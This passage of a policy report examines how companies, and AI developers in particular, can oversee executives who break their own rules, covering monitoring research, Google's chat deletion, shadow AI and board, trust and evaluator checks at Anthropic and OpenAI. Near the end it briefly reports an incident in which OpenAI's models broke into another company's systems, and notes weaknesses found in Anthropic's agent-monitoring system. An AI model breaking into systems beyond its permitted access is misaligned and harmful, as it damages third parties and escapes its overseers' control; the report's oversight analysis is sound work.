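Formal audits may also make other people less watchful. Olken's experiment also tried to involve villagers in monitoring the roads, with little effect on average. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) found that these efforts reduced losses in villages without an audit but not in villages with one. This matters to companies because colleagues uncover things about leaders that logs don't record. Mira Murati, for example, checked Sam Altman's claim about the legal department herself. If OpenAI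 had employed somebody to review Altman's conduct, she might have left the checking to them.

### When monitoring backfires

Other research suggests that monitoring can increase rule-breaking. Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, surveyed more than 100 US employees and found that those who were monitored were more likely to ignore instructions, take unapproved breaks and steal office equipment. Because employers might simply monitor people who misbehave, the researchers also ran an experiment. They told half of another 200 employees that they would be under electronic surveillance, then gave all 200 tasks and a chance to cheat. The employees who expected surveillance cheated more.

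Thiel and colleagues think that people under surveillance feel less responsible for their own conduct. Monitored participants were more likely to say that the person in charge of the surveillance was responsible for their behavior. They cheated less if they felt fairly treated. The researchers manipulated fairness by varying how respectful the administrator was and whether participants got the cash they had been promised.

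*Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2021) reports an experiment in which misconduct by gig workers fell when the employer told them about its values, for instance through an ethics code. Telling them that it was also monitoring them largely cancelled this benefit.

These experiments conflict with the hospital trial less than they seem to, because the hospital confronted people with a specific act it had already detected, whereas Thiel's participants knew only that somebody was watching. Thiel and colleagues accept that monitoring can deter a particular offence when a response follows immediately, as with shop workers who know they will lose their jobs if a camera catches them stealing.

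The conflict between Thiel's experiment and Vance's study is harder to resolve, because both concern people who merely expect scrutiny. Thiel's is better evidence on this point, since it measured cheating rather than intentions. A general announcement that "executive activity may be monitored" is therefore probably the worst way to introduce a review, because it makes leaders feel watched without telling them what the reviewer is looking for or what will happen if the reviewer finds it.

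### Google's disappearing chats

People who know that someone may read their records can also stop creating them. In September 2008, Kent Walker, Google's general counsel, and other top executives told staff that internal chats would disappear after 24 hours unless somebody changed the setting. In his email, Walker wrote that Google faced several legal and regulatory matters and that the change would help avoid "inadvertent retention of instant messages", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Google’s Pichai Refutes DOJ Allegations of Deleting Evidence*. Google relied on employees under a litigation hold, an instruction to preserve evidence for a lawsuit, to save their own chats.

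According to a trial presentation by the US Department of Justice (2024), Sundar Pichai, who became chief executive in 2015, testified that he knew chats were deleted by default even for employees under a legal hold. He never changed this and said he had not considered doing so. In October 2021 he asked in a group chat, "can we change the setting of this group to history off", and someone deleted the request nine seconds later, according to a court exhibit from the US Department of Justice. The rest of the chat seems to be about preparing questions and answers for an event, so there is no sign that he was hiding anything serious.

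*Revisiting Litigation Alleging Google Discovery Violations* (Edelman, 2025), which is critical of Google's conduct, quotes training material that called chat "better than email" because Google didn't retain it in the same way. It also describes Susan Wojcicki, then chief executive of YouTube, suggesting that a colleague send something by chat because it was "off the record". Pichai testified in a case brought by Epic Games that he didn't recall trying to delete a message.

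Three federal judges criticised Google for this. James Donato, who heard the Epic case, found an "intentional failure to preserve relevant evidence" and decided the jury could assume the missing chats would have hurt Google. Amit Mehta, in a case about Google's search business, expressed surprise at how far Google went to avoid leaving written evidence. Leonie Brinkema, in a case about its advertising technology, wrote that Google's disregard of the rules on evidence "may well be sanctionable". She imposed no sanctions because she had already ruled against Google on the evidence that survived, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says*.

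In the terms used for the chatbot ban, Google's 2008 change was a revision of its own rule, but deleting messages that the law required it to keep was circumvention. Nobody can say how many of the deleted chats would have shown wrongdoing. Still, the case shows that displacement can happen on approved company tools as well as on personal phones. A reviewer who read every executive's email would have missed Google's unlogged chats.

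Leaders with expertise in record-keeping can also destroy records. In September 2026 Judge Susan Illston found that Karen Evans, a former acting head of the US disaster agency FEMA, had destroyed Signal messages during a lawsuit with "intent to deprive" her opponents of them. Burris reports in *Trump officials caught 'intentionally destroying' evidence during court battle* that Evans had shortened the auto-delete timer on one chat after becoming a defendant. She had previously been chief information officer of the Department of Homeland Security, in charge of its policies on preserving records.

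### What a sample can find

An invented example shows how much displacement weakens a review. Suppose an executive has 3,000 sessions with AI tools in a year and breaks a rule in 60 of them, or 2%. All of them are in the company's logs, and a reviewer reads a random 150. The chance that all 150 are clean is 0.98¹⁵⁰, so the chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

The executive then hears about the review and moves 45 of the 60 sessions to her own phone. Of the 2,955 sessions left in the logs, 15 break a rule, which is about 0.5%. The chance of finding one falls to

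1 − 0.995¹⁵⁰ ≈ 53%

| Logged sessions that break a rule | Chance that a sample of 150 finds one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 149 |
| 1% | 78% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 53% | 598 |
| None, because all have moved | 0% | No sample is large enough |

The executive breaks the rule just as often as before, but the share of violations in the logs has fallen by three-quarters. The company may be worse off, because it has no controls on her phone and can't find out later what she entered there. A board that looked only at the review's findings would still conclude that it was a great success.

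These figures also assume, optimistically, that the reviewer recognises every violation. A reviewer who recognises only half of them has the same chance of finding one as a perfect reviewer would if there were half as many. With all 60 violations still in the logs, that chance would be 78%.

A reviewer can also have a high chance of finding something over a year but a low chance of catching any particular act. The reviewer reads 150 of 3,000 sessions, so each violation has a 5% chance of being in the sample. With the $5,000 penalty used earlier to illustrate deterrence theory, the expected penalty for one violation is $250. This is well below the $1,800 that the executive gained from using the banned chatbot, but it would exceed her gain if improvements to the approved tools cut that gain to $180.

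The deterrent also weakens for someone who breaks the rule often. Her first violation in a year raises her chance of being caught from zero to 5%, but a sixty-first would raise it by only about 0.2 percentage points, because the reviewer would very probably have caught one of the first sixty. If the penalty is the same however many violations the reviewer finds, she has little reason to stop. One solution is for the reviewer to read all of a leader's sessions after finding one violation, and to base the consequences on the total number found.

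### Conditions for a review to work

The logs have to be complete, and the leader must not control them. Somebody outside her chain of command should decide how long the company keeps each kind of record, including chats, and the system should record any change to the settings. Complete logs also include data about each message as well as its text. Raw Story's *Judge hammers Trump DOJ for scrubbing forensic evidence in her misconduct probe* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Judge April Perry rebuked the US Justice Department for handing over emails without the data that could show whether Chicago's top federal prosecutor had read them. Similarly, a chatbot log that kept the executive's question but not the attached file would show that she had asked for a shorter version of something, but not that it was a draft board paper.

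The person reviewing a leader's logs should not depend on that leader for their pay or job. The Indonesian audits worked to some extent even though the auditors belonged to a distrusted agency, which suggests that an imperfect outsider can still be useful. An honest subordinate might be a better judge of what the leader was doing, but would take a much greater risk by writing it down.

The reviewer should check only whether the executive followed a published list of safeguards, and ignore things like how often she uses AI or how clumsy her questions are. This limit is partly for fairness, which weakened the harmful effect of monitoring in Thiel's experiment. It would also ease the reluctance of leaders who, in TrustedTech's survey, worried that their employer would see how much they used AI.

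Findings need a follow-up, and the hospital's experience suggests starting with a prompt, specific message to the leader about what the reviewer found, which takes little effort. A leader who continues after receiving one should have to explain herself to the board. Waiting until the end of the quarter to send the message would lose much of the benefit, since among hospital staff who got no email, more than 25% of further violations came within ten days of the first.

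Finally, the company needs some way to notice activity outside the logs. A message always has a recipient, so a leader's texts about business may turn up on a subordinate's phone. A sudden drop in her use of the approved tools after a review begins would also be a reason to ask questions, much as Bank of America started tracking employees who weren't using their company phones. A chatbot on her own phone is harder to detect because no colleague is involved. Emailing the board paper to a private address to get it onto the phone would leave a trace in the company's systems, but photographing the screen would not. Log review will probably fail against a leader who is determined to hide what she does, and the company will have to rely on limiting what she can access.

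Several companies could test the review on executives by introducing it for a randomly chosen group a year before the rest. Outside researchers could then compare, in confidence, how the two groups used logged and unlogged channels. Executives would have to agree to let the researchers examine their phones, and those with the most to hide would be the least likely to agree.

### Privacy, privilege and secrecy

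A leader's logs may mention a colleague's medical problem, a complaint about a manager or her own divorce. The reviewer can avoid reading most of this by examining only work accounts, checking first which tool the leader used and what kind of file she attached, and opening the text only if these suggest a violation. Some violations would then go unnoticed. Explaining the process in advance also helps. Thiel and colleagues cite a survey in which explaining the scope and purpose of monitoring raised employees' acceptance of it by about 70%.

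Privacy can also be good for the company. Bernstein found in *Transparency Paradox* that workers at a Chinese factory hid what they were doing from observers, sometimes by using codes, and that giving groups of workers a little more privacy improved their performance. Some of what they hid was useful experimentation. An executive who expects a reviewer to judge every rough draft may stop experimenting, which is another reason to check for specific violations rather than general good judgment. But it is hard to argue that leaders deserve more privacy than their staff, whose logs the company may already search.

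In the US, attorney-client privilege generally protects confidential communications made with a lawyer to get legal advice. Showing logs of these communications to an outside reviewer can put that protection at risk. A lawyer who doesn't report to the leader could remove privileged sessions before the reviewer sees them. The finding should then state how many sessions the lawyer removed.

The leader should not decide what is privileged. Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation* quotes Pichai's admission that he had marked emails as privileged "just to indicate that they were confidential", not because he wanted legal advice. In the advertising case, Google withdrew or reduced its claims of privilege over more than 40,000 documents. If the leader could exempt a session by adding a lawyer's name to it, the review would depend on her honesty,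 just as the ban did.

Companies also have a self-interested reason to avoid written findings, since an opponent in a lawsuit may demand to see them. A finding that the chief executive broke a security rule three times could be very damaging in court. Some companies would prefer to discuss the matter privately and leave no record, but then nobody could later establish whether the board knew or what it did. Donato's ruling against Google shows that missing records can also damage a company.

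For an AI developer, the most serious objection is secrecy. Its leaders discuss unreleased models, unfixed security flaws and the company's defences against theft. A reviewer who can read these discussions becomes a privileged insider, and a hostile state might find the reviewer easier to recruit than the chief executive. The company can limit the danger by letting the reviewer read sessions only on a secure system, without making copies, and by having somebody else check the reviewer's own access. The finding can describe the rule the leader broke without repeating the secret. The company could also keep the finding but delete the session text after a fixed period, provided any dispute is over and there is no legal duty to keep the text.

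## Whether better approved tools reduce violations

Reviewing leaders' logs makes it riskier to break a rule but no less tempting. Better approved tools are meant to reduce the temptation, on the theory that people break rules mainly because the permitted way is slow or poor. On this view, the executive pasted her board paper into a banned chatbot because no approved tool could shorten it late at night, and she would have used an approved tool if the company had given her one as good.

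There is good evidence that slow procedures and poor tools lead people to break rules. The evidence that better procedures and tools reduce violations is much weaker, and the best-known figure for the effect has no clear origin.

### What people do when the permitted way is slow

Kirlappos and colleagues identified "shadow security" through interviews that show how this happens. The 118 participants held junior to lower-middle positions at a multinational, and 108 of them said they actively protected the information they handled. Many still broke rules when security got in the way of their work.

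| Problem | Participants who reported it | Example of a workaround |
|---|---|---|
| Security blocked the task | 53 | Having a sender change a file's extension so that it got through |
| Complying made work slower | 47 | Moving files on an unencrypted memory stick |
| IT support or access set-up was slow | 38 | Logging in as a colleague |
| There were too many passwords | 37 | Writing them down |
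| Information wasn't available in time | 28 | Letting a colleague into one's email |

One participant described a new team member who got access to the systems about four months after joining, when he was about to leave. Until then he had used other people's logins. Setting up his account in a day would have removed his reason to use theirs.

The memory stick case is less clear. The employee didn't have an encrypted stick, but also said that using an unencrypted one was quicker and easier than following the policy. Handing out encrypted sticks would remove the first reason but perhaps not the second.

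The interviews also contain some evidence that people comply when doing so is easy. Nineteen participants said they behaved securely because it took almost no effort or came with some other change at work. One worked near a new wing with shared desks, where nobody could leave papers out because someone else might use the desk the next day.

*Comply or die is dead* reports a survey of 1,256 employees, which confirmed that conflict with productive work was the main cause of non-compliance. But neither project supplied a better tool and measured its effect. The participants at the multinational volunteered through a company newsletter, so people with a grievance about security may have been more likely to take part.

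A bigger problem for this report is that none of those participants was an executive. A junior employee may have no way to get a better tool, and eight participants said the company seemed to ignore the security concerns they raised. An executive who approves the company's rules can usually have someone look for a better chatbot, even if buying one takes months. Poor tools are therefore a weaker excuse for her than for her staff, unless she has asked for something better and is still waiting.

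### An 89% reduction with no clear source

Articles about shadow AI often repeat that unauthorised use falls by 89% when an organisation supplies approved tools. *Shadow AI explained*, by the security company Vectra AI, presents this as a general finding and credits "Healthcare Brew, 2026", but elsewhere attributes the figure to a single unnamed healthcare system, where clinicians also saved 32 minutes a day. TechRadar's opinion article *Shadow AI and agents like OpenClaw are hijacking corporate data too easily* also attributes it to one healthcare system, which had replaced a ban with approved tools, but gives no source. Del Águila's *Shadow AI Is Not a Policy Problem, It Is a Strategy Signal* instead credits research that Microsoft published at a 2026 security conference.

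Healthcare Brew (2026) did cover unauthorised AI that February, citing a survey of more than 500 healthcare workers by Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells professional software. In the survey, 17% admitted to using unauthorised AI at work, but a one-off survey can't show a fall. The study behind the 89% figure, if there was one, remains unidentified. None of the three accounts explains how unauthorised use was counted or how long the fall lasted. None gives the number of people covered either, so the 89% could be a fall from nine users to one.

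Even if the 89% figure is accurate, clinicians may not have changed their behaviour. If the healthcare system lifted its ban and approved a chatbot they were already using, most of the unauthorised use would have become authorised immediately. The change could still be an improvement, for instance if the approved version came with a contract protecting patients' data. But the figure wouldn't then support del Águila's conclusion that nearly all shadow AI fills a gap in the official tools, because it wouldn't show that anyone had switched from one tool to another.

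A second large figure has a known source but doesn't measure the effect of better approved tools. Aona's *How an Australian healthcare organisation cut Shadow AI prompts by 92.8%* describes an unnamed customer that had already approved Microsoft's Copilot assistant, but whose staff still sent 446 prompts to other AI tools. Aona, which sells the browser extension and monitoring system used, reports that the number fell to 32 in 30 days after the organisation blocked unwanted sites and began checking prompts before staff could submit them.

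Copilot was available throughout, so supplying it can't explain the fall. If anything, the case shows that people may not switch to an approved tool until the alternatives become harder to reach. The published account has no comparison group, and a browser extension wouldn't detect prompts that staff typed into their own phones.

Supporters of better tools also point to the failure of bans. TechRadar's article cites a finding by the company Software AG that 46% of employees would keep using unapproved tools after a ban, and UpGuard's *The State of Shadow AI* reports that 45% of workers find ways around blocked applications. Vectra AI adds the example of Samsung, which banned ChatGPT in 2023 after engineers pasted source code into it, then decided to develop its own AI system. These examples give reason to doubt that a ban is enough, but they don't show that a better tool would have stopped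 the same people. Vectra AI doesn't report what Samsung's engineers did after the company decided to build its own system.

### What users think of their approved tools

Cybernews' *The AI approval paradox* (2025) found that 52% of employers had approved or provided AI tools, but only 33% of the employees using those tools said the tools fully met their needs. At most about 17% of all employees (33% of 52%) therefore had an approved tool they considered fully adequate.

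"Fully" is a demanding standard, so the survey's overall rate of unapproved use is more informative. If 59% of workers used unapproved tools and 52% had approved ones, at least 11% were in both groups. That means at least a fifth of the workers with an approved tool also used an unapproved one. They may have done so because the approved tool was poor, or because they preferred one they already knew.

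In a Wolters Kluwer (2026) survey, 45% of healthcare providers who had used unapproved tools said their main reason was a faster workflow, and 24% said it was better functionality than the approved tools offered. The combined 69% fits the idea that most violations are about getting work done. But the survey included only about 250 providers. If 17% of them had used unapproved tools, the same share as in the whole survey, these percentages come from about 40 people.

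An employee who cites better functionality has compared the tools and found the approved one worse. An employee who cites a faster workflow may have no approved tool, or may face a slow process for getting approval to use one. IBM's *Is rising AI adoption across the US workforce creating shadow AI risks?* reports that nearly 40% of workers prefer outside AI tools for their features, so their companies would have to improve the approved tools as well as provide them.

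Some people don't know they are breaking a rule. Alex Tyrrell, the chief technology officer of Wolters Kluwer's health division, told Healthcare Brew that workers may not have a clear idea of which tools are allowed. Labeling the approved chatbot might reduce these workers' violations as much as improving it would.

### The British government's advice

The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has accepted most of this argument. The NCSC's 2023 guidance *Shadow IT*, which covers unapproved technology of all kinds, attributes the problem mainly to staff struggling to do a task with the approved tools. It recommends a simple, fast process for requests and quick access to unusual services under some control, which can be tightened later if necessary.

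In September 2026 the NCSC applied similar reasoning to AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* reports that the agency warned shadow AI would probably persist, because employees adopt new services faster than organisations can assess them and provide approved alternatives. The NCSC advised organisations to try to reduce shadow AI rather than eliminate it. David Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, said organisations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools". According to ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'*, the agency also wants employers to find out why staff use unapproved tools, which would make it easier to choose secure alternatives.

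The NCSC's advice is sensible, and the agency has nothing to sell, but the advice is not evidence of how well it works. The NCSC cites a figure that 71% of UK employees have used unapproved AI tools. That figure comes from Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations*, and Microsoft sells one of the most common approved alternatives.

The agency's point about speed matters because an approved tool falls behind the alternatives while the company is vetting the next one. Suppose a chatbot provider releases a noticeably better version every 60 days and the company takes 90 days to approve each one. Staff will always be one or two versions behind what they could use on their own phones. If approval took 15 days, they would be behind only a quarter of the time. A company that buys an excellent tool once but doesn't speed up its approvals could see unapproved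 use return within months.

The 2023 guidance also advises employers not to blame or punish people who adopt unapproved technology, because doing so would lead their colleagues to hide what they do. This seems to conflict with an on-the-record review, which ends in a written finding that names a leader. The conflict is smaller if the company treats people according to how much power they have over the rule. An analyst who reports her own workaround has given the company useful information and should not be punished for it. An executive who could have changed the rule or asked for an exception needs that protection less, though it would be wise to treat her more gently if she reports herself.

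### People who would not switch

Some people break a rule for reasons that a better tool doesn't address, most clearly when they want no record. The head of the Bank of America trading desk moved his traders to Signal even though the bank had given them phones for texting within the rules. His main objection to the approved phones was that the bank kept records of the texts, and the bank couldn't stop keeping them without defeating the phones' purpose.

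Habit is a milder obstacle. The NCSC acknowledges that people may find it natural to keep using a service they know from their personal lives. The executive may have months of saved conversations in the banned chatbot and know how to phrase requests to it, so a new tool of equal quality would be worse for her at first. The company could make the switch easier by buying the business version of the chatbot people already use, if it passes the security checks.

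Others think the rule is meant for somebody else. This may explain the correlation between security knowledge and regular unapproved use in UpGuard's survey. If knowledgeable workers trust their own judgment over the policy, a better approved tool may not get them to switch, because they will use whichever tool they judge best for each task. But if they know more only because they use AI heavily, they may benefit most from a good approved tool and be the most likely to adopt it. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking participants about their security knowledge before a trial of better tools.

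A person who wants a better tool may not switch to it completely. In the earlier example of gains and penalties, the executive kept using the banned chatbot after getting better tools because she was very unlikely to be caught. The acting head of CISA reportedly used ChatGPT even though his department had its own chatbot.

Better tools can help catch thieves, even though thieves aren't breaking rules to do their jobs more easily. Kirlappos and colleagues point out that widespread non-compliance creates noise that makes signs of an attack hard to detect. Suppose monitoring flags 500 suspicious file transfers a month, of which two are thefts and the rest are staff working around a slow system. If a better system removed 80% of the innocent transfers, the security team would have about 100 to check and could investigate each more thoroughly.

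### Better tools where staff already have the best models

An engineer at a frontier developer has little reason to use a competitor's public chatbot for its quality, since she may have a stronger model at work. The approvals around that model are more likely to slow her down or inconvenience her, so for an AI developer, providing better tools would mostly mean improving its procedures.

Release reviews are one process where improvements may reduce violations. A safety review that takes three weeks and starts only when the product is finished gives everyone involved a reason to argue that the model doesn't need one. The developer could start the review earlier, hire more reviewers, or agree in advance which small updates need only a short check. It should not save time by reviewing less carefully, because a review that approved everything within an hour would eliminate violations but also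 most of the protection. Faster reviews might have removed the motive for the disputed claim that GPT-4 Turbo didn't need a review, but only if the motive was to avoid delay.

A quick way to request exceptions would help the researcher whose test is due tomorrow and whose approval takes two days. Following the NCSC's idea of fast access with tightening controls, the developer could give her the unrestricted model tonight for a stated test, with a limit on the number of requests and an automatic end date, and examine the case more fully in the morning. This would be a poor way to grant access to a model's weights, because the developer can't take back a copy once it's made. The developer should also count exceptions, because if it grants the same one every week, the rule probably needs revising.

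Researchers also need somewhere to do risky work without evading the controls. One participant at the multinational carried two company laptops, a locked one for everyday tasks and an unlocked one with separate virtual areas for installing software. A developer could similarly offer a secure research environment, a set of isolated computers where staff can run a model without its usual safeguards but can't copy the weights out or connect it to the internet. However, Kirlappos and colleagues warn that someone who gets tired of carrying two laptops may travel with only the one with wider access. Likewise, if moving ordinary results out of the secure environment takes a day, researchers will run their experiments elsewhere.

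The last candidate is for people who dislike being watched, like some of the leaders in TrustedTech's survey. A developer could keep full logs but stop managers from browsing them, and let a reviewer open them only under published conditions. This would give leaders privacy from their colleagues while still recording what they do. It might reassure an executive who fears looking incompetent, but it wouldn't help if the executive is afraid of getting caught.

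### A staggered test

A company could test the claim by dividing its teams at random into, say, four groups and giving the better tool to one more group every three months. The groups still waiting for the tool would serve as a comparison. This is fairer than permanently denying the tool to some teams, and it avoids the main weakness of a simple before-and-after comparison, as these invented results show.

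| Unapproved sessions per person per month | Before | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Teams with the new tool | 10 | 4 |
| Teams still waiting | 10 | 8 |

The tool probably halved unapproved use, although the first row alone shows a 60% reduction. Unapproved use also fell among the teams still waiting for the tool, perhaps because of a news story about a leak. Without the tool, the first group's figure would probably have fallen to 8 as well, instead of to 4.

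The main outcome would be the number of sessions per person per month in which someone puts company material into an unapproved AI service. The company should finalize its list of unapproved services before the trial starts, so that approving a service people already use doesn't count as a success. It should also apply the same blocking and monitoring to every team, or it will repeat the problem with Aona's figure.

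Network records would cover company devices but miss personal phones. For those, the researchers could use a survey method that protects people who admit to breaking a rule. Each person privately flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and otherwise answers truthfully whether they used an unapproved service on their own phone for work that month. Nobody can tell what any particular "yes" means, but if a share *p* of people really did so, the expected share of "yes" answers is

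½ + ½ · *p*

so 65% answering "yes" would imply that about 30% had done it. With 600 people the margin of error is roughly 8 percentage points. With a dozen executives it is more than 50, which makes the method useless for one company's leadership. Testing leaders properly would require many companies to run the same trial and pool their results.

An AI developer would need to measure a different outcome, because its staff are more tempted to skip approvals than to use outside chatbots. It could compare when model runs and releases began with when they were approved, and calculate the share that started without a required approval or recorded exception. It should also plant some known problems in the material it sends for review. If reviewers caught fewer of them after the process became faster, the change that reduced violations would also have reduced safety.

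In each group, the company could also send half the teams a private message soon after it notices a violation, like the email that worked so well at the hospital. This would show whether better tools reduce violations on their own or, as the example of gains and penalties suggests, only with some detection.

The researchers should report the results by rank. If better tools halved unapproved use among analysts and managers but barely changed it among executives, poor tools would be a weak explanation for why leaders break their own rules. If executives responded as strongly as everyone else, poor tools would explain much of their rule-breaking, and a company could reduce it by improving the tools, without changing anyone's character.

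## Who can check leaders and privileged staff at an AI developer

Faster approvals remove one reason to break a rule, but someone still has to turn down the requests that shouldn't be approved. At an AI developer, six kinds of people might do this.

| Checker | What they see | Whom they answer to | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal security | Access requests, logs and changes to systems | Executives | An employee's access, often within minutes |
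| Release review board | The models and test results that colleagues send it | Usually the chief executive | A release, if the company waits for its approval |
| Company board or trust | What executives report, plus any reviews it orders | Shareholders, or the trust's own rules | Almost anything, including the chief executive's employment |
| Outside evaluators | Whatever their agreement with the company allows | Their own organisation | Nothing directly |
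| Regulators | Reports that the law requires, and what they find by investigating | Governments and courts | Conduct that breaks the law |
| Whistleblowers | What their own jobs show them | Usually a manager | Nothing directly |

### Security staff and release reviewers

The security plans that Anthropic published in October 2024 include manual and automated monitoring of access to model weights, a security review of every infrastructure change, and outside testers who simulate an insider attack. These measures are suited to checking an engineer, because the security team can suspend her account and then investigate. The same plans give oversight of the security programs to an "Executive Risk Council" sponsored by the company's executive leadership. An analyst who noticed something odd in the chief executive's access would therefore be reporting it to people close to him.

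A company could reduce this problem by letting its head of security report directly to a board committee, and by requiring the committee's consent before anyone dismisses her. Many companies already treat their head of internal audit this way.

A release review board sees less than the security team. It examines only the models people send it, so it can't object to a release it hasn't heard about. Its members are normally employees, who may own shares that gain value when a product succeeds.

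*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, shares the final decision with the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Both are co-founders of the company. McCandlish may well be willing to disagree with Amodei, but because they built the company together, requiring both to sign off provides less independence than it appears to.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

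Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public describes how control is divided between a trust and the founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single special share that lets it elect a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds another, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the election of the remaining directors. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

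If most of the founders can't agree, their share is voted in the same proportions as the public's shares. The founders' share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, though the company's rules allow the trust's power to be amended.

The directors chosen by the trust could therefore outvote the others and dismiss the chief executive, and the founders' share gives them no vote on who fills those seats. Whether the directors would do this depends partly on what they know. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the right to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers the company selects, and committed to briefing the trust regularly. These measures are useful, but they concern the company's risk assessments and don't let trustees read a leader's logs.

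The trust currently has four members and one empty seat. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other members are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. They have varied expertise, but they would probably need outside help to evaluate a disputed safety test.

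The board also has a safety and risk committee, which consists of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most directors. A controlled company doesn't need an independent nominating and governance committee, and Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee.

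### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's equivalent body has more direct power over releases. Under terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025, the Safety and Security Committee sits within the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors of the company that makes the products. The committee can demand extra protections or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair at the time, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sat on the foundation's board and could attend the company's board meetings, but was not a director of the company.

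Anthropic's trust acts mainly by choosing directors, so it would be slow to stop a single release. OpenAI's committee could in principle stop one quickly. Although OpenAI's foundation and company have separate boards, the committee is not fully independent, because most of the foundation's directors, including Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board when the agreement took effect.

Neither structure guarantees that a dismissal would last. In 2023, a staff revolt brought Sam Altman back after OpenAI's board fired him. A board that may have to remove a chief executive needs both the votes and evidence it can show to employees.

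### What METR saw and could publish

METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's claims about risk. In May 2026 it concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support the claim that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low (METR, 2026). In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section of the company's August report. Anthropic had the right to veto that review or redact any of it, but did neither.

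The deepest review followed in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of access to internal records and staff. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held around fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

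METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

This matters for oversight because the public wording of Anthropic's August report, though consistent with the company's private estimate, understated how close the company might be to an important threshold. The report said that AI was speeding up the company's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa recounts that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two. The company thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly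 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models available in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, and also found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

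Readers can't fully check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, which is much better than silent editing. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

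Secrecy about training methods is easier to justify than secrecy about a leader's conduct. An evaluator could report that a chief executive had skipped a required approval without revealing how the company trains its models. Any agreement that lets a company redact a review should therefore bar it from redacting findings of this kind, or at least let the company's board and a regulator read the full version.

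### Evaluators with a desk in the building

METR's assessment took place because Anthropic agreed to it, and Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a more permanent arrangement. Independent evaluators would work in the developer's offices with access similar to that of employees who do the same kind of risk assessment. They could question staff, attend meetings and compare what the company tells them with what they observe.

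Two short trials preceded the paper. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found weaknesses the company hadn't known about. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which the company's models had broken into another company's systems. The investigators had no direct access to some of the relevant data, which limited what they could establish.

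Amodei has since said that Anthropic is "unilaterally committing" to having evaluators inside the company, an arrangement that Charnock and colleagues describe as ongoing. Altman has also promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. These are the most significant promises of outside scrutiny that either leader has made, but they are voluntary, and each leader could revise his own promise.

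Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment by evaluators who would publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information for narrowly defined reasons. The evaluators would control the rest of the text and say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. They would take serious unresolved concerns to the board or to a body such as OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trust, and eventually they could take the most serious ones to a government body.

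The proposal focuses on AI agents and model behaviour and doesn't directly address executives who break their own rules, but the access it describes would be well suited to overseeing them. Evaluators could examine the register of exceptions and check whether each release had its approvals. Employees may also tell evaluators on site about concerns they haven't raised with management. The paper lists this as a risk to the company's secrets, but it is a clear advantage when the concern is about a manager.

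The paper suggests that exit clauses could let a developer withdraw from an assessment before the evaluators publish anything. This would undermine assessments as a check on leaders, because a chief executive who expected an embarrassing finding could end the review. A better clause would let the company withdraw but require it to announce the withdrawal, and would have the unfinished findings sent to the board.

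### What the law requires

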